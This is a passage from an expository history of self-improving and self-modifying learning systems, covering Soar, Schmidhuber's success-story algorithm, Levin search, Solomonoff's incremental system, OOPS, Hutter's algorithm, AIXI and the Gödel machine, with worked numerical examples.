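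Suppose a delivery program has a route that takes 60 minutes. A second route takes either 45 or 85 minutes, with equal probability, so it averages 65 and the program would choose the first. A calculation would reveal how long the second route takes. Half the time, the program would switch and save 15 minutes, so the expected gain is 7.5 minutes. The calculation is therefore worth running if it takes 2 minutes but not if it takes 10. If the second route instead takes either 62 or 68 minutes, the calculation is useless even if it takes no time, because the program would choose the first route either way.

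This rule doesn't remove the regress, because estimating the expected gain also takes time. Russell and Wefald used an estimate that took little computation, based partly on how much similar computations had helped in the past, and their program didn't reason about whether to make it. They also simplified the problem by judging each computation as if the program would act immediately afterward.

That simplification can make a program stop too soon. Suppose the second route has two stretches of road, and each is equally likely to add 4 minutes to the 65-minute average or take 4 off. Checking one stretch gives an estimate of 61 or 69 minutes, neither of which beats 60. But if both stretches are fast, the route takes 57 minutes. This happens a quarter of the time, so checking both saves 45 seconds on average. If each check takes 12 seconds, running both is worthwhile, but a program that judges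 them one at a time will run neither.

### When learned rules slow a program down

Learned rules have costs and benefits too. A rule saves time only when it applies, but the program has to check whether it applies at every step. Steven Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning*, studied this in PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules to guide its search. He defined a rule's utility as:

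utility = average saving × how often the rule applies − average cost of matching it

A correct rule can slow a program down if checking whether it applies takes more time than it saves. Suppose a rule saves 40 milliseconds each time it applies, but applies only once in 1,000 steps. If each check takes a tenth of a millisecond, checking the rule at every step takes 100 milliseconds per 1,000 steps. A program can learn thousands of such rules, each from a success, and end up slower than when it started. This became known as the utility problem. To address it, Minton had PRODIGY estimate the utility of its rules and discard those whose estimates turned negative. Friedberg's machine and Eurisko also scored parts of themselves, but neither had such a direct measure of whether a part was worth keeping.

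Soar had a worse version of the problem, because a single chunk could take very long to match. If a chunk has five conditions and ten facts might fit each one, there may be 100,000 combinations to check. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and Its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, proposed allowing each attribute of an object only one value. Then each condition leads to at most one fact, and matching time grows only in proportion to the number of conditions. However, some chunks become less general, so Soar may need to learn more of them.

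*In Pursuit of Mind* also describes early doubts about whether such systems could match tens of thousands of rules efficiently. The standard matching method shared work between similar rules, but it still slowed down as rules accumulated. Robert Doorenbos largely answered these doubts in his thesis, *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (1995), with a technique called unlinking, which skips matching work that cannot currently produce a match. It allowed systems to learn more than 100,000 rules without slowing down much. Both improvements were designed by people, and Soar could not redesign its own matcher even though the matcher limited its learning.

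Soar still came closer to self-improvement than GPS, TEIRESIAS, FOL or 3-Lisp, because it produced useful new rules without a person choosing them. But a chunk mostly lets Soar do quickly what it could already do slowly, much like Yampolskiy's example of a compiler that optimizes itself. This speedup can matter a great deal when the slow way would take years. Soar learns only from impasses, so once it has a rule for every choice in a task, it stops learning there, even if the rules are bad.

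## Schmidhuber's self-modifying learners and the success-story algorithm

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on learners that, unlike Soar, could also change how they learn. By 1994 he had a rule for undoing changes that didn't help.

### Evolving the programs that do the evolving

Schmidhuber's diploma thesis in Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), built on genetic programming. This method keeps a pool of programs, makes new ones by altering or combining the better ones, and discards the worse ones. The operations that alter and combine programs are usually simple and fixed, such as swapping two random pieces. Schmidhuber proposed evolving these operations too, which he called meta-evolution. A higher pool would contain programs that modify the programs in the pool below. These modifiers would earn reward when the programs they produced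 did well. Another pool would contain programs that modify the modifiers, and so on without limit.

It is a design for what Good had called learning of type II and higher, but each extra level requires much more testing. Suppose that testing a sorting program takes 1,000 lists, and testing a modifier means testing 100 of the sorting programs it produces. If testing a modifier of modifiers then means testing 100 of the modifiers it produces, each one takes 10 million lists.

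Schmidhuber later called the explicit levels unnatural in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994). The thesis also explored an alternative, a language in which programs could act on themselves, so that all the levels would collapse into one. Schmidhuber drew on Eurisko and Cyrano for this and built a small version. He admitted in the abstract that its results showed no concrete cases of self-reference, and that his computers were far too slow to make such cases likely.

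In slides from a talk, Schmidhuber (2017) labeled his thesis "First concrete RSI" (recursive self-improvement). This is hard to accept, because Eurisko had already run on a real machine and edited its heuristics for editing heuristics. Schmidhuber objected that in Eurisko and similar systems, people had made many essential parts unmodifiable or had provided no convincing way to assign credit across the whole system. But by his own account, the self-referential designs in his thesis also had no convincing way to assign credit.

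### A network that can rewrite all its weights

In an ordinary neural network, a fixed algorithm outside the network changes the weights. Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) described a network that could also change its own weights. Every connection has a binary address, which is ten bits long in a network with 1,000 connections. In a network of that size, ten output units select a connection to read, and a special input unit receives its weight. Ten more output units select a connection to change, and another, Δ, sets the size of the change. Other input units receive the network's latest errors.

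In simplified notation, the weight w of each connection changes like this:

w_new = w + Δ · g(distance between the connection's address and the selected address)

The function g is 1 when the addresses match and close to 0 when they don't. If Δ is 0.2 and the selected address is 0000000101, connection 5 gains 0.2 and the others hardly change. If connection 5 helps to select addresses, the network has also changed how it will select the next weight to alter.

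Schmidhuber trained the network's initial weights with gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps that reduce the error. After each training sequence, it adjusts the initial weights so that the network's total error should be lower next time, taking into account the changes the network makes to itself during the sequence. Gradient descent, the address system and the error measure stay fixed.

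Schmidhuber called the design a "thought experiment" and reported no runs. The computation per time step grows roughly with the square of the number of connections, reaching on the order of 10 million operations for 1,000 connections. He warned that training could easily get stuck at a point where no small adjustment helps. A year later, he added that gradient descent needs training sequences that the experimenter can repeat, so it can't take a learner's entire history into account.

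### The success-story algorithm

The learner in Schmidhuber's 1994 report has a single life, with no resets between attempts at a task. Its behavior depends on a row of memory cells and a table that gives the probability of each instruction in each cell. The learner draws an instruction for the current cell, carries it out and moves on. Most instructions do arithmetic, move data or act on the outside world, but a few raise or lower probabilities in the table. All instructions are equally likely at the start, so the learner initially changes its table at random. Some of these changes make further changes more or less likely, so the learner needs no separate meta level.

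Before each change, the learner saves the old probabilities on a stack, a list from which it always removes the newest item first. It also records the time and the total reward so far. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, gave the acceptance rule its present name. At a checkpoint, the learner does the following:

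1. If the stack is empty, carry on with life.
2. Calculate the average reward per step since the latest surviving change, and the average since the surviving change before it (or since the start of life if there isn't one).
3. If the average since the latest change is higher, keep everything that remains and carry on.
4. Otherwise, undo the latest change by restoring the saved probabilities, and go back to step 1.

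A "change" here may be a batch of edits, which the learner keeps or undoes together. If R(t) is the total reward at time t, and the surviving changes began at times t₁, t₂, …, tₖ, then after every checkpoint:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(tₖ))/(t − tₖ)

Suppose a learner has earned 50 units of reward after 100 steps. It made change A at step 40, when its total was 12, and change B at step 80, when its total was 40.

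| Measured from | Reward since then | Steps since then | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Change A | 38 | 60 | 0.63 |
| Change B | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |

The learner undoes B because the rate since B is lower than the rate since A. It then keeps A because the rate since A, 0.63, is higher than the rate over its whole life, 0.50. Between A and B the learner had earned 28 units in 40 steps, or 0.7 per step, so its rate did fall after B.

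If the learner had earned 16 units after B instead of 10, the three rates would be 0.56, 0.73 and 0.80, and the learner would keep both changes. The rate since A would also rise, from 0.63 to 0.73, because of the reward earned after B. Schmidhuber intended this, since A may have made B possible. In the sorting program with 40 changes, change 7 would get credit for everything earned after it, including the benefits of changes 8 to 40. Assigning credit this way is crude, but it works in a single run and needs no second copy of the program.

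The clock keeps running while the learner computes or undoes changes, so time spent on either lowers the averages. The learner can also influence when the next checkpoint comes. This helps when two changes are harmful separately but useful together, as in the Avida populations that reached EQU through a harmful mutation. The protected core consists of the comparison rule, the stack and a minimum probability for every instruction. The minimum probability ensures that the learner never completely loses the ability to change itself.

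### Mazes, keys and polynomials

In one of the 1994 experiments, the learner could write numbers into 30 variables, numbered 0 to 29. After each round of 1,000 steps, it received a point for each variable that contained its own number. All the variables then went back to 0, so variable 0 started each round correct. A version that couldn't change its own probabilities averaged 1.41 points per round over a billion steps, which took about half a day on a workstation. The self-modifying version was averaging about 23.7 by the end. In another experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid with obstacles. The average trip took 12,637 time steps without self-modification and, by the end of the run, 79.7 with it.

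These differences are large, but the comparison version couldn't learn at all, so the results show that the self-modifying system learned but not that it did better than a learner with a fixed method. Schmidhuber wrote that the studies were "not designed to impress".

Progress came in bursts. In the task with 30 variables, the record stayed at 21 correct variables for nearly 100 million steps, and then rose from 23 to 26 in under 18 million. Some of the surviving changes had altered the probabilities of the change-making instructions themselves, which is at least a sign that the system was learning how to learn.

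The 1997 paper contains a better test of the acceptance rule. Schmidhuber and colleagues used Levin search, which tries programs in an order that depends on their probability and running time, to guide an agent to several goals in a maze. Whenever the search succeeded, an adaptive version made the instructions in the successful program more likely. The number of goals rose from four to seven in the course of a run. The researchers compared the adaptive search with and without the success-story algorithm, choosing the best learning rate for each version:

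| Total steps in the run | Reset when a goal was added | Knowledge carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search alone | 1,670,000 | 1,820,000 |
| With the success-story algorithm | 1,050,000 | 873,000 |

Carrying knowledge over made the whole run faster with the acceptance rule and slower without it. One reason was that after reaching goal 5, the search was too strongly biased toward the shortest program that solved it. As the search for goal 6 continued without reward, the average reward fell and the learner undid some of its changes. This made jump instructions more likely again, which helped because the program for goal 6 needed a different jump. By the end, 63 changes to the probabilities remained, compared with 996 without the rule.

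The researchers also gave a self-modifying learner five functions of increasing difficulty, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million trials, it computed the hardest almost perfectly. Its program had two subtractions to get x + y − z, three multiplications that each squared the previous result, and a jump back to the start. They estimated that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials. This comparison overstates the learner's advantage, because the learner had four easier functions to build on, while random search would have to find the hardest one directly.

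The learner made about 500,000 changes to itself during this run, and only about 200 survived. It soon began to modify itself much more often, then less often near the end, when there was little left to learn. Schmidhuber and colleagues found it hard to determine how much the learner had improved at using self-modification.

In another experiment, two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other before either could reach a goal. At first, they reached a goal about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. After a billion cycles, the average attempt was 60 times shorter. Several versions of Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, could not solve the task.

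### How a bad change survives

The rule guarantees that reward has come faster since each surviving change than it did before. It doesn't establish that the change caused the increase, and it includes no statistical test for luck. If every step brings a reward with probability one half regardless of what the learner does, a useless change will pass its first checkpoint about half the time.

Later checkpoints will undo many of these changes, but a harmful change that got through by luck can survive if a good one follows it. Suppose a learner earns 0.3 per step until step 40 and then makes change C, which will cut its long-run rate to 0.2. By luck it earns 8 units in the next 20 steps, so C passes a checkpoint at step 60. The learner then makes change D, which raises its rate to 0.8 per step. At step 100 its lifetime rate is 0.52, its rate since C is 0.67 and its rate since D is 0.80. Both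 changes survive, although the learner might do better without C. It would have to undo D before it could undo C, but it could instead make a new change that reverses C's effect.

Schmidhuber did not consider this a catastrophe, since useless changes that survive usually do so because later changes more than made up for them. His view is reasonable when mistakes do little harm. But the rule measures only reward, so harm that doesn't reduce reward has no effect on which changes are kept.

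A changing environment causes similar errors. If rewards become more plentiful at step 85 for outside reasons, a change made at step 80 gets the credit. If they become scarcer, the learner undoes its latest changes, including good ones. It can't tell whether the world has changed or its own earlier actions are now having an effect. Undoing a change restores the old probabilities but not the state of the world. Schmidhuber and colleagues also gave no guarantee that the learner would find the best policy or improve at a particular rate.

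### Learning algorithms inside neural networks

In 2001, Schmidhuber's former student Sepp Hochreiter and others went back to training networks by gradient descent. They used long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of network that can retain information over many steps. Schmidhuber (2020) recounts in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* that the network learned to learn whole families of functions, such as all quadratic functions of two variables. At each step, it received a new input along with the correct answer to the previous one. After training, its weights stayed fixed, and it learned each new function through changes in its activations, the temporary signals passing through it. Gradient descent had therefore produced a learning algorithm, but the network couldn't rewrite its own weights.

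Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, returned to the 1993 idea with a more practical way of changing weights, closely related to the attention mechanism of modern language models. In slightly simplified notation, a weight matrix W receives an input x and produces four outputs:

y, k, q, β = W φ(x)

W_new = W + σ(β) · (W φ(q) − W φ(k)) ⊗ φ(k)

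Here y is the answer, and the other three outputs, k, q and β, determine how W changes. The functions φ and σ keep the numbers within a suitable range, and ⊗ builds a matrix from two lists of numbers. The update moves the matrix's response to k part of the way toward its response to q, and β sets how far. One update can change many weights, whereas the 1993 network was meant to change them one at a time. The new matrix then produces the next k, q and β, so each update affects the next. Gradient descent trains only the starting matrix.

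Irie and colleagues compared this network with DeltaNet, a similar design in which a separate set of fixed weights generates the updates. When the networks had to sort photographs into five classes after seeing one example of each, both scored 47.0%. With five examples of each, DeltaNet scored slightly higher, 62.7% to 61.4%. In another test, the images switched without warning from handwritten characters to photographs. The two networks were nearly equal on the characters, but on the photographs the self-modifying network scored 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%. The gain is small, but it came after the switch, when changing how a network learns should help most. This comparison is also fairer than those of 1994, because both networks could learn.

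Unlike the success-story learner, this network while running makes every change to its weights without testing it. Gradient descent has already selected a starting matrix whose changes were useful in training. If a new task differs too much from the training tasks, the changes may be harmful, and the network has no record of its old weights to restore.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Self-Referential Meta Learning*, used no separate training procedure for the self-modifications. Their system gave more computing time to versions of a network that performed better, and this was enough to improve its self-modifications on simple control tasks. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) instead kept gradient descent and used the 2022 matrix to learn an algorithm for continual learning, in which a network must learn new tasks without losing the ability to do old ones.

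More recent designs combine self-modification with simpler or more restricted parts. *Nested Learning* (2025) introduced Hope, which pairs a small self-modifying memory with a larger one that follows a simple learning rule and updates its parts at different frequencies. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapted the self-modifying part to images, but unrestricted updates made it unstable, so the design limits the size of each update. In *AutoHebb* (2026), networks had to revise their ranking of items they weren't seeing, as when one new comparison joins two ranked lists. The researchers couldn't get this to work with fewer than two sets of changeable weights, though they did not prove it impossible.

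*Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) is closer to the 1987 thesis. Its networks change the parameters of their own copies, and they evolve without gradient descent. An earlier self-reproducing network, a "neural network quine" from 2018, could predict its own weights, but the copies were imperfect, and after some generations they could no longer do their other task. Later networks avoided this by copying some of their weights exactly and generating only the rest.

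## Universal search and asymptotically optimal problem solvers

For a large class of problems, Levin search, which guided the agent through Schmidhuber's maze in 1997, is at most a constant factor slower than any other method. None of the earlier designs had this guarantee. Its usefulness depends on the size of the constant and on whether a program can reduce it by learning.

### Levin's universal search

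The Soviet computer scientist Leonid Levin stated the result in one sentence of a two-page paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973). The result concerns problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, a program can check a proposed solution of x + sin x = 3 just by substituting it into the left-hand side.

To solve such a problem, Levin search tries every possible program rather than every possible answer. The number of candidate answers grows exponentially with the length of the answer, but a short program can produce a very long answer. Levin later recalled that he got the idea from work by Andrei Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff, who had used a universal machine to define how much information an object contains.

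The search runs all programs in parallel. A program that is l bits long gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so every extra bit halves its share. (To keep the shares from adding up to more than 1, no program may be the beginning of another.) Whenever a program outputs an answer, the search checks it, and it stops at the first correct one. A program that runs forever wastes only its own share. If some program of length l needs t steps to produce the right answer and have it checked, then:

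total time ≤ 2ˡ × t

Suppose the program is 20 bits long and needs 1,000 steps. It gets one step in every 1,048,576, so the whole search takes about a billion steps, or about one second on a computer that does a billion steps per second. If the program still needs 1,000 steps but is longer, the search takes about 13 days at 40 bits and more than 36,000 years at 60 bits.

The method is optimal in the sense that the factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If the best program takes n² steps on a problem of size n, Levin search takes at most 2ˡ × n² steps, which grows at the same rate. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) remarks that such a general solver would seem too good to be true.

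Running every program at once takes a lot of memory, so practical versions work in rounds. In each round, the search gives every program its share of a time limit T, and if none succeeds, it doubles T and starts again. Repeating the earlier work increases the total running time by only a small constant factor.

### What a better search bias saves

The shares don't have to depend on length. If the search assigns probability p to a program, finding that program takes about t/p steps, and 2⁻ˡ is one choice of p. These probabilities are the search bias.

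The 20-bit program might consist of five instructions from a set of 16. If all 16 are equally likely, its probability is (1/16)⁵, or about one in a million. Suppose the program uses only three different instructions, and a better bias gives each a probability of 1/4. The program's probability rises to (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024, and the search needs about a million steps instead of a billion.

The other 13 instructions now share the remaining quarter of the probability. A program that uses five of them would take about 360 times as long to find as before. A bias therefore helps only if it suits later problems.

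Levin search on its own never changes its bias, so if it gets the same problem again, it will take as many steps to solve it as it did the first time.

### Solomonoff's incremental system

Solomonoff wanted the search to learn from each problem it solved. The system in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1986) alternates between solving a problem by Levin search and updating its probabilities. To update them, it looks for a shorter description of all its stored information, including the new solution, for about as long as it spent on the problem. Patterns that recur in past solutions get short codes and therefore high probabilities.

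In one of his examples, the system learns arithmetic notation from lines such as "35, 41, + : 76". It builds programs from seven symbols. R₁, R₂ and R₃ stand for the three items before the colon, and the other four stand for arithmetic operations. The program "R₁, R₂, Add" gives 76 and starts with a probability of (1/7)³, or 1 in 343. After many examples, the system has found that the first symbol is nearly always R₁, the second is nearly always R₂, and a plus sign goes with "Add", so the right program for the next addition has a probability close to 1.

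Solomonoff called t/p the "conceptual jump size" of a problem, where t is the time needed to test a solution and p is the solution's probability. A trainer who knows a solution can calculate the jump size in advance and, if it is too large, present easier problems first. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, he considered a solution that takes a microsecond to test and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which would take more than 300 years to find. If earlier solutions let the system describe it in half as many bits, its probability would be 10⁻⁸ and the search would take 100 seconds.

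Solomonoff guessed that his system could shorten its descriptions by a factor of two or three. He based this on a compression program that had shrunk a file of Lisp code by a factor of 6.33, but he discounted much of that reduction because it came from long function names. The result shows that existing code is repetitive, but a new problem may be hard because its solution doesn't resemble earlier ones.

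Finding a shorter description is also a problem the system can work on, so it could use its search to improve the probabilities that guide the search. Solomonoff pointed out that nobody would need to tell the machine it was working on part of itself. A person would do the compressing at first, and the machine would take over once it had learned enough. In a 2002 summary in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he wrote that the whole system could "effectively replace itself" with a more efficient one.

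This would satisfy even the strict definition of Pu and colleagues, because the system could revise the procedure that revises its bias. But it was mostly a plan. In 1986 Solomonoff wrote that "very little has been programmed", and in the later paper, having the system improve its own probabilities was still the second phase of the project. *Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) describes a version for desktop computers that adjusts its probabilities, reuses earlier solutions and looks for frequently occurring pieces of code.

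### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

In Schmidhuber's maze, what the adaptive search learned from one goal had sometimes slowed it down on the next. In 2002 he presented the *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (OOPS), which avoids this. It stores every successful program permanently and does not change the initial probabilities. Later programs can call the stored ones, or copy and edit them.

OOPS divides its time on each new task equally between two searches. One extends the latest successful program and tests the extensions only on the new task, since the stored program already solves the earlier ones. The other tests new programs, which must solve every task so far. If the old solutions don't help, OOPS wastes only half its time on them. It takes at most about eight times as long as an ideal search with the same bias, because splitting the time, doubling the time limits, and undoing the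 effects of failed programs each contribute a factor of 2.

OOPS runs the beginning of each program before it chooses the rest, so the beginning can also change the rest of the search by raising or lowering the probabilities of the instructions that may follow. If the program fails, OOPS restores the old probabilities. Programs cannot change the rule for dividing time, the test for success or the stored programs.

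Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. But a short recursive program can produce them all. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it.

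Without any training, OOPS couldn't solve the puzzle for more than three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then gave it 30 easier tasks first, to teach it about recursion. The nth task was to write n 1s followed by n 2s. After these came 30 Hanoi tasks, with up to 30 disks:

| Time since the start | What OOPS had solved |
|---|---|
| Less than a second | One 1 and one 2 |
| About a minute | Up to three of each |
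| 0.3 days | All 30 easier tasks |
| More than a day | Hanoi with two disks |
| About 3 days | Hanoi with three disks |
| About 4 days | Hanoi with up to 30 disks |

The early solutions for the 1s and 2s were clumsy because OOPS kept adding to its previous program. At the sixth task it found a new recursive program of five instructions, which then solved the remaining 24 tasks in about 20 milliseconds. Similarly, the program it found for three disks worked for any number of disks, and OOPS spent most of the last day running it.

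The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions in the stored program for 1s and 2s, and the other seven solve the puzzle, using several of those instructions. Schmidhuber calculated that this made the search about 1,000 times faster, cutting it from years to days. This is a clear case of a program using an old solution to change how it searches for a new one.

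Schmidhuber had given OOPS a lot of help, however. He chose the training task because it needed recursion, supplied instructions for moving a disk and for swapping the roles of two pegs, and made the instructions that OOPS would need for each set of tasks more likely in advance. He noted that if he had allowed only the instructions in the last part of the solution, OOPS could have solved the ten-disk puzzle in under an hour with no training. Conventional planning programs tended to fail above 15 disks, but they searched for sequences of moves, which double in length with each added disk, while OOPS searched for a program whose length stayed the same.

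OOPS also can't invent easier tasks for itself, and a badly chosen training sequence can take longer to solve than the final task alone. Useful parts of stored programs get harder to find as the programs accumulate. The guarantee requires an environment that OOPS can reset after each failure, which rules out most work with real robots.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search works only when answers are easy to check. The product of two large matrices, or tables of numbers, is not easy to check, because no known method of doing so with certainty is much faster than multiplying them. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), Marcus Hutter, a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group, got around this by checking programs instead of answers. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that "well-defined" here means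 that solutions have formal proofs of correctness and time limits that are quick to compute.

Hutter's algorithm starts with a program p\* that is correct but may be slow. It then runs three processes side by side:

- **A** gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs. Whenever a proof shows that some program p always gives the same answers as p\* and never exceeds a time limit t, A adds p and t to a list.
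- **B** gets 10% and calculates the time limits on the list for the current input, keeping track of the lowest.
- **C** gets 80% and runs the program with the lowest limit so far. It gives up after one step, then two, then four and so on, each time switching to the best program available. When a program finishes, C prints its answer.

For every program p that has such a proof, the time the algorithm takes on an input x satisfies:

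time ≤ 5 · tₚ(x) + dₚ · (time to calculate tₚ(x)) + cₚ

Here tₚ(x) is the proven time limit, and dₚ and cₚ are constants that don't depend on x. The factor of 5 arises because restarts can multiply C's running time by 4 and C gets only 80% of the computation time. Requiring proofs also lets Hutter avoid a conflict with Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program.

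The standard way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps. If an undiscovered method takes n² log n steps, and this can be proved, Hutter's algorithm would take about five times as long as that method on large enough matrices.

The constant cₚ includes the time it takes to find the proof. For a proof of L bits, cₚ is about 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹, multiplied by a factor that grows with L². A proof of 1,000 bits would fit into 125 characters of text, which is very short for a proof that a program is correct and fast. Even without the L² factor, cₚ would be about 10³⁰³ steps for such a proof. A modified version could remember the proofs it had already checked and so do this search only once, but even one search would take far too long.

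The algorithm replaces the program it runs but never changes its own code, so it doesn't get better at finding proofs. It also can't put itself on its own list, because its proof system would have to prove that the algorithm always gives the right answers. That proof would establish the proof system's own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

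### An ideal agent that never changes its code

Hutter also designed AIXI, an agent that acts in an unknown environment to collect as much reward as possible. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the first action in the plan with the highest expected reward. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber called it theoretically optimal but uncomputable, meaning no computer can run it.

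A time-bounded version outperforms any other agent that has a program of at most l bits and takes at most t steps per action, but it needs on the order of t × 2ˡ steps per action. If l is 300, that is about 10⁹⁰ times the other agents' limit.

AIXI learns only by adding to its record of observations. Its rule for choosing actions never changes, and computing that rule faster would bring no benefit because AIXI's definition assumes unlimited computation. Ideal behavior therefore does not require self-modification, which becomes valuable when computation takes time and better code can reduce that time.

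### How large can a constant be?

These results are mathematically sound, but "optimal" is misleading. The guarantees apply as problems grow without limit, and they allow a constant so large that it dominates the running time on every problem anyone will ever have. Schmidhuber compared this to the last runner in an Olympic 100-meter final, who may be only a constant factor slower than the winner but won't find that comforting. In the OOPS paper, he conceded that Levin's and Hutter's algorithms could be viewed as "academic exercises", and quoted Levin's joke that "only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite."

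Better hardware can't remove constants of this size. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the limits of physics, might take a minute to find a 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps. It would not find a 300-bit program of this kind within the next few centuries.

The guarantees for OOPS and Solomonoff's system are more meaningful, because they show that each search is slower than the best possible search with the same bias by at most a small factor. But all the difficulty remains in choosing the bias. Solomonoff's theorem put Levin search within a factor of 2 of the fastest method, and he warned against reading it as a claim to have solved most of AI. The theorem assumes that somebody has already put everything useful into the probabilities.

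The defenders' best reply is that a solver could reduce its own constants. Hutter suggested replacing the blind search for proofs with a good theorem prover, though a person would have to make that change. Schmidhuber argued that a program able to rewrite all of its code could make such changes itself. His Gödel machine can start by using a form of Levin search to find proofs, then replace that search as soon as it proves that doing so is worthwhile.

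This reply shows that the constants need not be permanent, but the original search must still find the first improvement with its constants at full size. If the shortest useful proof is 1,000 bits long and the search has no guidance, the solver will never be able to speed itself up. Self-improvement can help only if the initial bias allows the search to find the first improvement. It did in the Hanoi experiment, after Schmidhuber had chosen the instructions, adjusted their probabilities and picked the right task to start with.

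## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

Hutter's algorithm looks for proofs that other programs are fast, but it never changes its own code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that can rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements about their own provability.

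### A solver, a searcher and a set of axioms

The initial software has two main parts, which share the processor. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any program, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for ways to improve the software. It relies on proof instead of trial because the machine has only one life. Testing how well a behavior works over a whole life would use up that life, while checking a finished proof takes little time.

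The machine's goal is a utility function. Schmidhuber's standard choice is the reward that the machine can expect from now on:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here s is the machine's complete internal state, Env is the state of its environment, t is the current time step, r(t) is the reward at that step, and T is the last step of the machine's life. E is the expected value given s and Env, which is an average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Every computation takes time steps, so the formula automatically accounts for the time spent searching for proofs. A designer could choose a different formula, such as one based on the worst-case reward.

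To prove anything about u, the searcher needs axioms, which are statements it can use without proof. Schmidhuber listed six kinds. An imaginary machine that earns its reward by sorting lists might have these:

| Subject of the axioms | For the sorting machine |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory, and how long it takes |
| Rewards and costs | Each sorted list brings one unit of reward |
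| Environment | A new list arrives every second |
| Uncertainty and symbols | The usual rules of arithmetic and probability |
| Initial state | The exact text of the initial software |
| Utility | The formula for u |

The initial-state axioms describe the software that contains them. Schmidhuber answers the apparent circularity by pointing out that a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program, as a quine does. The environment axioms can be much vaguer than in this example, and might specify only that some unknown computer program generates the inputs.

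### The target theorem

A candidate rewrite is a program, called *switchprog*, that overwrites some or all of the software when it runs. It runs only if a single bit, the switchbit, changes from 0 to 1. For that, the searcher must first prove a target theorem, which in simplified notation reads:

u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0)

In words, running the candidate at time t₁ has a higher expected utility than leaving the software alone, in which case the proof search continues and may find a better rewrite later. The theorem refers to a future time because checking and switching take time, and the comparison has to be correct when the switch happens.

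The searcher uses a form of Levin search to try *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. Proof techniques build their proofs with six special instructions:

- *get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof.
- *apply-rule* derives a new theorem from earlier ones by a rule of logic.
- *delete-theorem* removes a theorem to free memory.
- *state2theorem* reads part of the machine's current state and adds what it finds to the proof as a fact.
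- *set-switchprog* makes a piece of the technique's working memory the candidate rewrite.
- *check* tests whether the latest theorem is a target theorem and, if so, carries out the switch.

No other instruction can alter the proof, so a technique can't insert a false step. The most unusual of the six is *state2theorem*, which lets the machine use its observations without deriving them from its initial state. Some parts of the memory change while the machine is reading them, so the instruction first checks that the part is readable and then labels the result with a time.

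### One rewrite, step by step

Suppose that the sorting machine will have 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, left at time t₁. Its sorting routine needs one second of processor time per list. Since the searcher takes half the processor, the routine actually needs two seconds per list and misses every other one. A rewrite could then happen like this:

1. A proof technique writes a sorting routine that is twice as fast into its working memory, along with commands for copying it over the old one. It makes this the candidate with *set-switchprog*. The copying will take one second.
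2. With *get-axiom* and *apply-rule*, it proves that the new routine sorts correctly and can keep up with the arriving lists. After the switch, the machine would miss only the one list that arrives during copying, so it would earn 359,999 units.
3. It proves a limit on what the machine could earn by waiting. Any other rewrite would also have to pass *check*, which on this machine takes at least ten seconds. The old routine would miss five lists in that time, so even a perfect rewrite afterward would leave the total at 359,995 or less.
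4. Since 359,999 is more than 359,995, the target theorem follows.
5. The *check* instruction recognizes the theorem, confirms that t₁ is still in the future, sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and runs the candidate. The new routine replaces the old one, and the solver and searcher carry on.

Step 3 is easy only because the machine can't sort lists that haven't arrived. If faster sorting always earned more, the proof would have to show both that the new routine beats the old one and that waiting for something better isn't worthwhile. One way to show the second is to prove that the rewrite leaves the searcher intact, so the machine can still make later improvements.

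Schmidhuber expected some speedups to be easy to prove useful. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible part of the machine's life to install, the machine only has to prove that making the rewrite has higher utility than not making it, which doesn't require calculating either utility.

### Why an accepted rewrite is "globally optimal"

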